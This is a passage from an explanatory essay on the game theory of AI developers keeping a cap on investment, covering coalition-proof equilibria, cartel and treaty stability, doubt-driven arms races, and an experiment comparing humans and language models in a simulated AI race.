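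They add that the offer would become self-signalling if retaliation left the cheater worse off than it would have been with no agreement. Suppose the three developers choose again every year, and one breaks the cap while its rivals keep it. It gets 8 that year instead of the 4 it would have had in an open race. If its rivals then race, it gets 4 a year from then on, so it still ends up better off than without the agreement. But if they can hold it to 3 a year, four years of retaliation cancel out its gain, and every further year is a loss. A developer that planned to cheat and cared enough about those later years would then prefer that nobody agreed to a cap.

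## Breakaway groups and developers outside the agreement

In the examples so far, a developer that broke the cap did so on its own. But two developers might leave the agreement together, perhaps to pool their compute, and other developers might never join. Either could make a cap fail even if no developer would break it alone.

### Two tests for joint deviations

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In 1959 Aumann proposed a stricter standard, the *strong equilibrium*. It requires that no group of any size can change strategies together so that all its members gain, assuming that no one outside the group changes strategy.

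In the three-developer game, the outcome where everyone caps investment meets this standard, because each developer gets a payoff of 9 and no other outcome gives any of them more. The outcome where everyone races fails the standard, because the three developers could switch to capping together and raise their payoffs from 4 to 9.

Strong equilibrium is often too strict a standard. In Susan and Roberto's prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to slack. It isn't a strong equilibrium, because they would both gain by agreeing to work hard, even though each would then go back to slacking. So the game has no strong equilibrium. Moreno and Wooders (1996) point out that an agreement should only have to withstand deviations that would themselves withstand further deviations.

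*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) offered a test without this flaw. It is meant for players who can discuss their plans freely but can't make binding commitments, as is the case for developers with a pre-play agreement. An equilibrium is *coalition-proof* if no group can improve on it with a joint deviation that the group's own members would keep to. The definition is recursive. Whether three players would keep to a plan depends on whether any two would desert it together, which depends on whether either of those two would then desert the other.

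For three players, the definition that Ambrus summarizes comes down to three steps:

1. Keep the outcomes from which no player gains by switching alone.
2. For each of these, fix one player's choice and look at the other two. Discard the outcome if those two could both gain by moving to a new pair of choices from which neither would then want to switch.
3. Of the outcomes that are left, discard any that is worse for all three players than another.

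In the three-developer game, leaving aside randomized strategies, the outcomes that pass the first step are all capping and all racing. Both also pass the second step, because two developers that left the cap together would get 6 each instead of 9, and two that left the race together would get 3 each instead of 4. The third step eliminates all racing because every developer prefers the 9 it gets when all cap to the 4 it gets when all race, which leaves all capping as the only coalition-proof equilibrium.

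### When restraint encourages restraint

This result holds for a whole class of games. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Strongly Coalition-Proof Equilibria in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, set two conditions, and the three-developer game meets both if capping counts as the higher choice. A player must have more reason to raise its choice when the others raise theirs, a property called *strategic complementarities*, and its payoff must go up when they do. The highest equilibrium is then the only one that resists every joint deviation its members would have an incentive to carry out. (If payoffs go down when the others raise their choices, it is the lowest equilibrium instead. If the game has only one Nash equilibrium, the second condition isn't needed.)

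Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, give arms races and competition in research and development as examples of such games. They show that the rationalizable strategies in these games have the same upper and lower bounds as the Nash equilibria. In the three-developer game, the bounds are all developers capping and all developers racing, so ordinary rationalizability rules out neither strategy.

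Coalition-proofness is much less informative when one player's restraint gives the others less reason to hold back. *Coalition-proofness in a class of games with strategic substitutes* (Quartieri and Shinohara, 2015) proves that in one class of such games, every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof if a deviation must benefit every member of the coalition, so the test rules out none of these equilibria.

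### A pair that gains by leaving

Suppose that when two developers race together and the third caps its investment, the two racing each get 9.5 instead of 6, perhaps because they pool their compute and share the lead. The other payoffs stay the same.

| The developer's choice | Both rivals cap | One rival caps | Neither rival caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 9.5 | 4 |

Capping by all developers is still a Nash equilibrium, since a developer that leaves alone gets 8 instead of 9. But if two developers leave together, each gets 9.5, and neither would go back to capping because doing so alone would reduce its payoff to 3. Capping by all developers therefore fails the second step of the test.

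If all three developers are racing, no two of them would gain by capping together, because each would get 3 instead of 4. All racing is now the only coalition-proof equilibrium in pure strategies, even though each developer gets 4 and would get 9 under a universal cap. There is no strong equilibrium, because two developers would gain by leaving a universal cap together, and all three would gain by switching together from racing to capping.

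Both of Milgrom and Roberts's conditions fail here. A developer gains 4 more from racing than from capping when neither rival caps, and 6.5 more when one does, so racing becomes more attractive once one rival caps. A developer that races also does better when only one rival caps than when both do.

Coalitional rationalizability, which lets groups rule out strategies by reasoning alone, also predicts racing. For any two developers, let t be the probability that one of them assigns to the third developer capping.

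- If its partner races, the developer expects 9.5t + 4(1 − t) = 4 + 5.5t from racing.
- If it caps instead, it can expect at most 9t + 3(1 − t) = 3 + 6t, which it gets when its partner is certain to cap.

The first amount is larger by 1 − 0.5t, which is at least 0.5. Racing is therefore a supported restriction for the pair, whatever they expect the third developer to do. The same holds for all three pairs, so the first round removes capping for every developer and each gets 4.

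The group of all three can't restore the cap, because its restriction to capping no longer has support. A developer that races could now get 9.5, more than the 9 it gets if everyone keeps the cap. The prediction changes abruptly with the breakaway pair's payoff. If the pair got 8.9 each instead of 9.5, both concepts would select the outcome in which all three cap.

### Would the third developer stand still?

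The pair gets 9.5 each only while the third developer caps. A developer that finds its rivals racing will race too, and the pair's payoffs then fall to 4. The coalition-proof test covers whether the two would stay loyal to each other, but it assumes that the third won't react.

This is a serious objection if the third developer can see what the others are doing. Suppose the three earn these payoffs every month. Each member of the pair gains 0.5 for every month their departure goes unnoticed and loses 5 for every month of the race that follows. If the developers don't discount the future, leaving benefits the pair only if it goes unnoticed for more than ten times as long as the race lasts.

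The objection has less force if everyone chooses once and in secret. The pair gains by racing together instead of capping together, whatever the third developer does. Each gets 9.5 instead of 9 if the third caps, and 4 instead of 3 if it races. The third developer can't react to the pair's choice, but it can predict it and will race as well.

Suspecting a private deal between its two rivals can be enough to make a developer race. If it sees a 20% chance that they will race together, and otherwise expects both to cap, its average payoff is 7.2 whether it caps or races. Above 20%, it should race. The same is true in the original game, but there a pair gains nothing by leaving the agreement, so the developer has much less reason to suspect a deal.

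Breakaway groups are a problem only for agreements with at least three parties. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) avoids this problem by assuming that the AI race is mainly between two states or blocs. In its model, a side that defects restarts the race. This improves its chance of winning, but both sides lose the protection from catastrophe that the agreement gave them. The most stable agreement is therefore the one that least improves the first defector's chance of winning. If the two sides are blocs, the argument also requires each bloc to hold together.

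### When no outcome is coalition-proof

Some games, such as the dollar-division game, have no coalition-proof equilibrium either. Suppose three developers under a cap divide 100 units of spare compute allowance by majority vote, as in that game, so any two can decide the outcome. Whatever the division, at least one developer gets something, and the other two could both gain by splitting that amount. Neither would back out of the new deal, because it would lose its larger share. But another pair could overturn that deal in the same way, so no division is stable.

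This can make coalition-proofness misleading even in games where it selects an outcome. Ambrus constructs a game in which three players each have three strategies. As long as they use only their first two, some pair can always find a better plan. The only coalition-proof equilibrium is for all of them to use their third strategy. Yet all three would be better off if they all gave up that strategy, whichever of the other two each played instead. Ambrus's own concept eliminates this equilibrium, which is coalition-proof only because the better outcomes are all unstable and the test compares it only with stable ones.

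A race could be coalition-proof for the same bad reason. The developers might all prefer any cap to racing, yet for each way of sharing out the allowance, some pair would overturn it. It would then be a mistake to conclude from the test that the race is their best stable option.

Ambrus concludes that coalition-proof equilibrium is reliable only if such an equilibrium also exists in every smaller game made by removing strategies. He proves that every coalition-proof equilibrium in pure strategies is then coalitionally rationalizable, so the two concepts can't conflict. The game with the breakaway pair meets this condition, so the predicted race doesn't result from such a conflict.

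### Caps that only some developers join

A developer can also stay out of a cap from the start and still benefit from everyone else's restraint. Critics of pacing have likened it to a cartel, and economists first worked out the theory of such outsiders by studying price cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models a cartel whose members hold back output to keep the price up, while the firms outside sell as much as they like at that price. In the model, members earn more as the cartel grows, but outsiders always earn more than members. The paper quotes the economist George Stigler, who wrote that firms give the promoter of a merger "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

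They call a cartel stable if it meets two conditions:

- *Internal stability*: no member would earn more by leaving.
- *External stability*: no outsider would earn more by joining.

With a finite number of identical firms, there is always a stable cartel, because a member's departure can lower the price by enough to offset its gain from leaving. But the stable cartel may be small. In d'Aspremont and colleagues' numerical example, it has three members whether the industry has four firms or four hundred. With five firms, their formulas imply that members earn about 10% more than they would without a cartel, and outsiders about 21% more.

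The same calculation works for a cap on AI investment. Suppose there are five developers, and racing brings each one that races a private gain of 2.5. Each developer that caps reduces a shared danger, and that reduction is worth 1 to every developer, including itself. Compared with everyone racing, a developer that caps alone gains 1 and gives up 2.5. Racing is dominant, so no developer would cap on its own.

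If some of them form a group that decides jointly whether its members will cap, a group of two would decide against it, because two caps are worth only 2 to each member and each gives up 2.5 by capping. A group of three or more would cap.

| Developers in the group | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member gets by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (they race) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
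| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | – | 4 |

Three is the only stable size for a group that caps. If one of the three leaves, the other two go back to racing, and the one that left gets 0 instead of 0.5. A fourth developer has no reason to join, because it gets 3 outside the group and would get 1.5 inside. With three capping, the five developers together gain 7.5, compared with 12.5 if they all capped.

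Adding developers wouldn't enlarge the group, because its stable size is the smallest whole number above the private gain from racing. If that gain were 4.5, all five developers would join, but each would be only 0.5 better off than in a race. A cap can therefore attract fewer developers when it could achieve more.

### What environmental treaties suggest

Research on environmental treaties reaches similar conclusions. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) finds in two models that when many countries share a resource, treaties can achieve little more than the countries would without cooperating. A text published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, explains one of these models with an example of ten identical countries that can each pay to reduce pollution.

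| Countries that sign | Each signatory's net benefit | Each outsider's net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

Three countries sign. The third gets 4,600 whether or not it signs, and the example assumes that it signs in a tie. A fourth would get 5,600 by signing and 6,200 by not signing, so it stays out. The treaty achieves only about 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

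Each of the three signatories reduces pollution by 40 units for every country in the treaty, so if one leaves, the other two each reduce pollution by 80 units instead of 120. The threat of this response keeps the three in the treaty. It is credible because doing less is in the remaining two countries' joint interest, but it is mild. According to the FAO text, many countries sign a treaty in Barrett's model only if full cooperation would gain them very little.

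*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of research on how environmental treaties form. Without additional incentives, the models typically produce treaties with two or three members, and never more than four under one common assumption about costs and benefits. Larger treaties can form when countries differ, but they have to include countries that gain a lot from polluting and suffer little from pollution, and those countries contribute little. Similarly, a long list of signatories to an AI cap could be misleading if many of them would barely have to change their plans.

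These numbers are small partly because of the standard assumption that when one member leaves, the others stay in the agreement. Grabisch and colleagues describe two alternatives, one in which a single departure destroys the whole agreement and another in which countries look ahead and work out who else would leave.

Suppose all five developers have joined the cap, so that each gets 2.5. A developer that leaves gets 4 if the others stay and 0 if the agreement collapses. If it looks ahead, it will expect one more member to leave and the last three to stay. It would then get 3, which is more than 2.5, so it leaves. With a sixth developer in the agreement, each member would get 3.5, and a developer that looked ahead in the same way would stay. A cap that everyone joins can therefore be stable when a smaller one isn't, but only if its members are right about how the others would respond.

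### Members that have to trust one another

The treaty and cartel models assume that members do whatever is best for the group, so a member can leave but can't stay in and cheat. This assumption matters in the five-developer example, where one of the three members would get 2 instead of 0.5 if it secretly raced while the other two still capped. Since racing is dominant, each of the three has this incentive, and a pre-play agreement among them would not hold.

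The calculation thus shows which developers would sign a binding cap, but it gives no reason to expect them to keep to a cap that nobody enforces. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. Models of stable treaty size explain participation and assume that members comply. The tests for joint deviations deal with compliance but don't predict who will agree to take part.

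A cap is easier to sustain in the original three-developer game in one respect, because an outsider can't gain by racing when both of its rivals cap. It gets 8 by racing and 9 by capping, so it would cap without signing anything. The difficulty in that game is mistrust, whereas in the five-developer game it is free riding, which remains even if everyone is sure what the others will do.

### An outsider that stays out

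Some developers may refuse to join a cap on any terms. In the five-developer example, the three members still gain from capping, because each developer that caps adds 1 to everyone's payoff, however many others race. In the three-developer game, the members have more reason to race if an outsider races, so two developers that can't bind each other will cap only if they think the third is at least 75% likely to cap.

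If the two developers can bind each other to a cap, that figure falls to 25%. Suppose they think the outsider is equally likely to cap or race. They then get 6 each on average by capping together and 5 each by racing together, so both would sign a binding cap. But if the outsider is certain to race, they get 3 each by capping together and 4 each by racing together, so even a binding cap would leave them worse off.

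A law or trade restriction might change the outsider's decision, but Barrett warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

The outsider's distance behind the leaders also matters. If the danger depends only on the most capable system, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, an outsider well behind the leaders adds no danger until it overtakes them, and the members can pace themselves without its cooperation until then.

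In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models how a follower catches up with a leader that has paused. The follower advances through its own research and what it picks up from the leader. It has less to pick up as the gap closes, so the leader stays ahead longer than the size of its lead would suggest. But compute keeps growing during a pause, so a country that secretly breaks the agreement needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In one of Gan's examples, two countries can sustain their agreement for just under 19 months. Growing compute would help an outsider in the same way, and the outsider would not need to hide its work.

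## How doubt about rivals can restart the race

A cap can fail even if no developer stays outside it and no pair would gain by leaving. In the three-developer game, a developer that expects its two rivals to decide independently should cap only if it thinks each is at least 87% likely to cap. Developers can lack that confidence even if none of them wants a race, since it is enough for each to suspect that another has doubts.

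### Which equilibrium is the safer bet

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed comparing equilibria by how much players would lose by leaving them. In a game with two players and two strategies, their method multiplies the losses each player would suffer by switching alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is *risk dominant*. In Aumann's game, a player that abandons mutual cooperation loses 1 (it gets 8 instead of 9), while one that abandons mutual defection loses 7 (it gets 0 instead of 7). The products are 1 and 49, so mutual defection is risk dominant even though both players prefer mutual cooperation.

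When both players have the same payoffs, the risk-dominant strategy is the one that does better on average against an opponent who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. In Aumann's game, that strategy is defecting, which yields an average of 7.5, while cooperating yields 4.5.

Restraint can also be risk dominant. In the simplified version of Fudenberg and Koh's game, two developers each choose to pace or race forever. As the danger rises, a developer needs less trust in its rival to choose pacing.

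| Hazard per year | Pacing is better if the chance that the rival paces is above |
|---|---|
| 0.26 | 83% |
| 0.30 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 32% |

A higher hazard makes racing against a rival that paces less attractive. It also reduces what a developer loses by pacing alone, because a lead is worth less if a disaster may soon end everyone's profits. Pacing therefore becomes risk dominant at a hazard of about 0.30.

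The three-developer game is less favorable to the cap. A developer that thinks it equally likely that two, one or none of its rivals will cap expects 4 from capping and 6 from racing. If it gives each rival an independent 50% chance of capping, it expects 3.75 from capping and 6 from racing, so it races in both cases. But it is not obvious why a developer should be so unsure when it knows its rivals also like the cap best.

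### What small private errors can do

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme offered a reason in 1993 using *global games*, in which payoffs depend on a fact about the world that each player observes with its own small error. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin developed the idea for games with many players, such as currency attacks.

Suppose the payoff from capping is the usual 9, 3 or 0 plus an amount x, which is larger if the next AI systems are more dangerous. Racing still yields 8, 6 or 4.

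- If x is above 4, capping is dominant, because even a developer that caps alone gets more than 4.
- If x is below −1, racing is dominant, because even a developer whose rivals both cap gets less than 8 by capping.
- If x is between −1 and 4 and everyone knows it exactly, all capping and all racing are both equilibria. The original game has x = 0.

Now suppose each developer has only a slightly inaccurate estimate of x. A developer with an estimate below −1 races. One with an estimate just above −1 would cap only if it were almost certain that both rivals would cap too, and it can't be, because either rival may have a lower estimate and race. So it races, which gives developers with slightly higher estimates a reason to race. Similar reasoning works downward from 4, where developers that are sure to cap give those with slightly lower estimates a reason to cap. If the errors are small, the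 two chains of reasoning meet at x = 2, with developers racing below that point and capping above it.

A developer with an estimate at that meeting point can't tell whether it is the highest, middle or lowest of the three, so it thinks it equally likely that two, one or none of its rivals have higher estimates and will cap. With that belief and x = 2, capping and racing both yield 6. The original game is below the meeting point, so all three developers race.

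Coalitional rationalizability selects the cap in the original game because Ambrus assumes that the payoffs are common knowledge, but in the global game they aren't. Suppose errors are never larger than 0.1 and a developer's estimate is 0. It knows that its rivals' estimates are between −0.2 and 0.2. But a rival with an estimate of −0.2 would have to allow that the first developer's estimate could be −0.4, and a developer with an estimate of −0.4 would have to allow that a rival's could be −0.6. After about five steps, the estimates reach values at which racing is dominant. Every developer knows that x isn't that low, but this isn't common knowledge.

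In the global game, developers can't restore the cap by reasoning as a group, because any developer with an estimate clearly below 2 has already ruled out capping through individual reasoning.

AI developers don't fit either theory neatly. They disagree openly about how dangerous their systems are, so their payoffs are probably not common knowledge. But they also see many of the same incidents and published test results, whereas in the global game each developer has only a private estimate. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) reviews research that found that a sufficiently precise public signal can bring back both equilibria. Shared evidence about the danger could therefore make a cap possible again, though it wouldn't guarantee one.

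### Afraid of the other side's fear

The idea that doubt reinforces itself is older than global games. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks Schelling is about to, or because he thinks Schelling expects him to.

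The political scientist Robert Jervis applied similar reasoning to states in the 1970s. A state may buy weapons only to defend itself, but its neighbors can't easily tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. They feel less safe and arm too, which leaves everyone worse off. This is the *security dilemma*, which Jervis described as a stag hunt. He thought such spirals happened partly because leaders didn't understand them.

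Baliga and Sjöström wanted an explanation for arms races that didn't rely on leaders' mistakes. They argue that if rational states all knew they were in a stag hunt, it is unclear why they couldn't settle on restraint. In a 1997 model by Andrew Kydd, some states are greedy and others only want security, and a state can't tell which kind it faces. If greedy states are rare enough, the others have no reason to arm. Baliga and Sjöström, by contrast, show that even a tiny chance of facing an aggressive rival can start an arms race.

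### How a few committed racers can make everyone race

In their model, two players decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Building corresponds to racing, and not building to capping.

| The player's choice | The rival caps | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | 0 | −d |
| Race | μ − c | −c |

Here d is the harm from falling behind, μ is the gain from getting ahead, and c is the player's own cost of racing, which can include a leader's moral reluctance or other uses for the money. Each player knows its own cost but only the distribution of its rival's. Both players know that the two costs are independent and always less than d, so each prefers to race if its rival is certain to.

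A player with a cost below μ is a *committed racer*, because racing is its dominant strategy. All the others would like best for neither side to race. If p is the chance that the rival races, a player races when its cost is below

(1 − p)μ + pd.

Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, μ is 0.1 and d is 20. Only 1% of players are then committed racers, but their existence affects the rest:

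1. A player that sees a 1% chance of facing a racer will race if its own cost is below 0.3. That is 3% of players.
2. With a 3% chance of facing a racer, players with costs below 0.7 also race, which brings the total to 7%.
3. The same reasoning raises the share to 15%, then 31%, then 62%, and then everyone.

The players reason through all of this before anyone acts. A typical player has a cost of 5, which is 50 times what it could gain by getting ahead. It would cap if it thought its rival was less than about 25% likely to race, but it still races because it expects its rival to reason the same way.

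Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for this to happen the *multiplier condition*. Let F(c) be the share of players whose cost is c or less. The condition is that

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c.

The left side is the expected harm to a player that caps while everyone with a lower cost races. If this harm is always at least as large as the player's own cost of racing, racing spreads to every player, and everyone racing is the only equilibrium for any μ above zero, however small.

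The spread can stop if few players have low costs. Suppose the share with a cost of c or less is (c/10)², and μ is 1, so that 1% of players are again committed racers. The reasoning then leads only a few more players to race, and it stops when 1.8% are racing. Everyone racing is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one.

This argument differs from the global-games argument because the two players' costs are independent and risk dominance does not affect the outcome. With uniformly distributed costs, μ = 0.1 and d = 12, mutual restraint is risk-dominant for about 31% of pairs given their actual costs, yet all of those pairs still race.

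The spread doesn't start if everyone knows that costs are almost certainly close to a particular value well above μ. It also can't start if one player's cost is common knowledge, because it requires the players to distrust each other. A developer that could prove how costly it finds racing might therefore reassure its rival without learning anything about the rival.

The model assumes that racing costs a player the same whether or not its rival races, which fits AI badly. If the main cost is the risk of a disaster that would hit everyone, much of that cost disappears when the rival is going to race anyway, as in Tan's model. Doubt would then spread more easily. If the whole cost disappeared in the example with evenly spread costs and d = 20, everyone would be racing after five steps of reasoning instead of six.

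### How talk can stop the spread

Aumann's objection seems to apply here, because every player wants its rival to cap, whether or not it plans to cap itself. Baliga and Sjöström show that talk fails in its most obvious form, where players with low costs announce that they are hawks and everyone else announces that they are doves. Listeners would arm against the hawks, so low-cost players would pretend to be doves, unless that didn't prevent a race either. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race is certain in that case.

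But a more complicated pattern works. With evenly spread costs, μ = 0.1 and d = 20, solving their equations gives the following groups.

| Group | Cost of racing | Share of players | Message | What they do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 0.7 | 7% | "Dove" | Race |
| Fairly tough | 0.7 to 1.9 | 11% | "Hawk" | Cap if the rival also says "hawk", otherwise race |
| Normal | Above 1.9 | 81% | "Dove" | Cap if the rival also says "dove", otherwise race |

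Without messages, both players always race. With messages, neither player races in about 68% of cases, and both race in about 21%. In the remaining 12% or so, a very tough player races against a normal one that trusted it.

The groups send different messages because some care more than others about knowing what the rival will do. Take a fairly tough player with a racing cost of 1.2. Calling itself a hawk provokes most rivals into racing, but it loses fairly little in a race and always knows what to expect. It avoids the loss of 20 from capping alone, and it can cap safely with another hawk. A normal player, with a racing cost of 5, loses much more in a race. It expects to lose about 2.0 by saying "dove" and 4.4 by saying "hawk", so it says "dove" and accepts a small risk that its rival will race while it caps. A very tough player also says "dove", but because it wants its rival to cap.

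This stops doubt from spreading. A normal player that hears "dove" still sees an 8% chance that its rival will race. That risk would lead any player with a cost below about 1.7 to race. But all of those players have already identified themselves as hawks, except for the very tough, who race anyway. The normal players all have costs above 1.9, so they can trust one another.

Aumann is still right that a peaceful message doesn't prove that the sender will cap, because every committed racer sends it. Baliga and Sjöström show that any talk that sometimes prevents a race must let committed racers take advantage of some peaceful players. The messages are useful because some players openly decline to sound peaceful. If every AI developer signed a pledge to cap investment regardless of its plans, the signatures would provide no information about those plans.

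The improvement also depends on how rare committed racers are. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of a race can be brought close to zero as committed racers become rarer. In the example, getting both sides to cap 96% of the time requires reducing committed racers from 1% to 0.01% of players. The improvement depends, too, on how the players interpret the messages. In another equilibrium, they use the same two messages but avoid a race only about half the time when committed racers are very rare. In a third, everyone ignores the messages and races.

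Baliga and Sjöström match these strategies to historical cases. In 1912 Britain tried to end its battleship race with Germany, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year. Germany took a tough line, and the race went on. In 1935 Germany agreed to keep its fleet to 35% of Britain's, but Hitler didn't intend to respect the treaty. The test ban that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1963 may have been sincere on both sides. These cases illustrate the categories but don't test the model, because it is easy to tell a sincere dove from an insincere one in hindsight.

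The proof covers two players, each choosing once, so it doesn't show that three or more developers could sort themselves this way. Baliga and Sjöström also treat each country as a single actor, but note that extremists inside a country might try to wreck negotiations. A company's leaders, investors and researchers could also disagree about racing.

### Doubt about how close a rival is

A developer can also be wrong about its rivals' abilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model so that luck also matters and the highest score doesn't always win. A number called *decisiveness* sets how much a small lead improves a state's odds of winning.

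In a comparison of states that know neither side's capability, only their own, or both, knowing neither is at least as safe as knowing only one's own. A state that can't tell whether it is strong or weak doesn't know whether cutting corners would help, and it knows that its rival is equally uninformed.

Learning the rival's capability can make the race safer or more dangerous. States that discover a large gap between them compete less, while states that discover they are nearly level cut safety sharply. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness. In one example, open information is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness is above 6 and less dangerous below 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning, on a scale where capabilities run from 0 to 1.44.

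Their historical examples point in both directions too. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would probably have slowed that race. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed how advanced the Soviet satellite program was, and the United States sped up its own, putting a satellite into orbit four months later.

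Hostility between rivals also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a leader and a laggard that can each use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard waits to use the technology until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize the results as showing that a larger gap reduces risk when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high, so evidence that a rival is far behind isn't always reassuring.

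They also consider disasters that the loser of the race could cause, which seems realistic for AI, since a failure at any developer might harm everyone. Each state's own precautions then protect it less, so it takes fewer. Suppose neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both sides' precautions count equally. Unless the states were already choosing full safety, each chooses only 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered.

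None of this explains why developers might switch from capping to racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a single equilibrium of the kind they study at each of the three levels of information. The level of information changes how much safety the states give up, but the states never face a choice between a good equilibrium and a bad one. Doubt about a rival's capabilities is therefore a separate problem from doubt about its intentions, and revealing capabilities might solve neither.

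### People in a simulated AI race

These models assume that players work through long chains of reasoning. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed what people do in a simple race. They recruited about 340 people online, paired them up and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also paid the following amounts:

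| The player's choice | The opponent plays Safe | The opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were level. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

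Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. A separate test of people's willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The paper is unclear about the 10% group, which the researchers added later. One figure's caption describes less Unsafe play in that group than in the other two, while the regressions indicate more, though not significantly.

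In unplanned analyses, people were more likely to play Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In one of the simpler regressions, this multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 2.4. That fits the idea that people respond more to one another's behavior than to the risk itself. However, in the planned regression, which allows for differences between pairs, the effect is less than half as large as in the comparable unplanned one and falls just short of significance (p = 0.057).

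The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After both players had just played Safe, people who were behind were more likely to play Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the full regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.11). In the estimates for people who had just played Unsafe themselves, those who were ahead were more likely to play it again, whatever the opponent had done.

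The experiment also can't show whether doubt turns a good equilibrium into a race. Unsafe pays 1.4 more than Safe in every round, whatever the opponent does, and it moves the player forward faster. The only reason to play Safe is the risk of a setback. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the opponent is certain to play Safe throughout. A player who also plays Safe gets 59, made up of 9 from the rounds and half the prize. A player who plays Unsafe once wins the whole prize and gets 110.4, with at most a 10% chance of losing it, for an expected payoff of about 99. So even a player with no doubts about the opponent would be tempted to play Unsafe, whereas a developer in the three-developer game prefers to cap if it is sure its rivals will cap.

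The risk is also private, whereas a disaster in the AI race models hurts everyone. The players couldn't talk to each other, so the experiment doesn't test whether a promise would have helped.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 a larger team that included Fernández Domingos and Han put AI language models in the same game. Their paper, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), compared seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds.

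| Player | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The models also followed different rules. With no instructions about personality, Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Most models repeated a few patterns of play, while the human participants varied much more. So a model with nearly the same average as people, such as GPT-5.4-nano, didn't necessarily play the way people do.

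The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using copies of the same model. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time as the group grew, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rose or fell steadily, and the comparison is hard to interpret because the payoffs change with the number of players. If everyone plays Safe, each player gets 0.33 a round with three players, nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five. Unsafe still gives a higher payoff in every round, so these larger games don't fill the gap that the human experiment left.

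It isn't clear that the models understood the game, either. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The models' play also depended on the personality they were given. Telling a model that the company's executive was highly tolerant of risk, rather than highly cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Because these instructions had such a large effect, the results are better evidence of how these models respond to prompts than of whether AI developers would trust one another to keep a cap.

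## Detecting a breach and responding to it

Doubt about whether others will keep to a cap does the most damage when developers choose once and in secret. If developers can watch one another, they can also sustain a cap by each keeping to it only as long as the others do. Whether this works depends on how quickly they notice a breach, how they can respond, and whether they would still want to respond once it had happened.

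### Stopping for good

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance their technology at the same steady speed until they stop. A firm that stops can't start again, but it keeps earning profits, which rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Risk comes from advancing the frontier. While the more advanced firm is still moving, a disaster that would end both firms' profits arrives at a hazard rate that may rise with the technology. Once both have stopped, there is no further risk. It is as if some unknown level of technology would trigger the disaster, and firms could discover that level only by reaching it.

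Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm whose rival has stopped then faces a simple trade-off. Going on raises its profit at some proportional rate but exposes everything it has to the hazard, so it should stop when the hazard reaches that rate. This gives two bounds on how far the frontier moves in any equilibrium:

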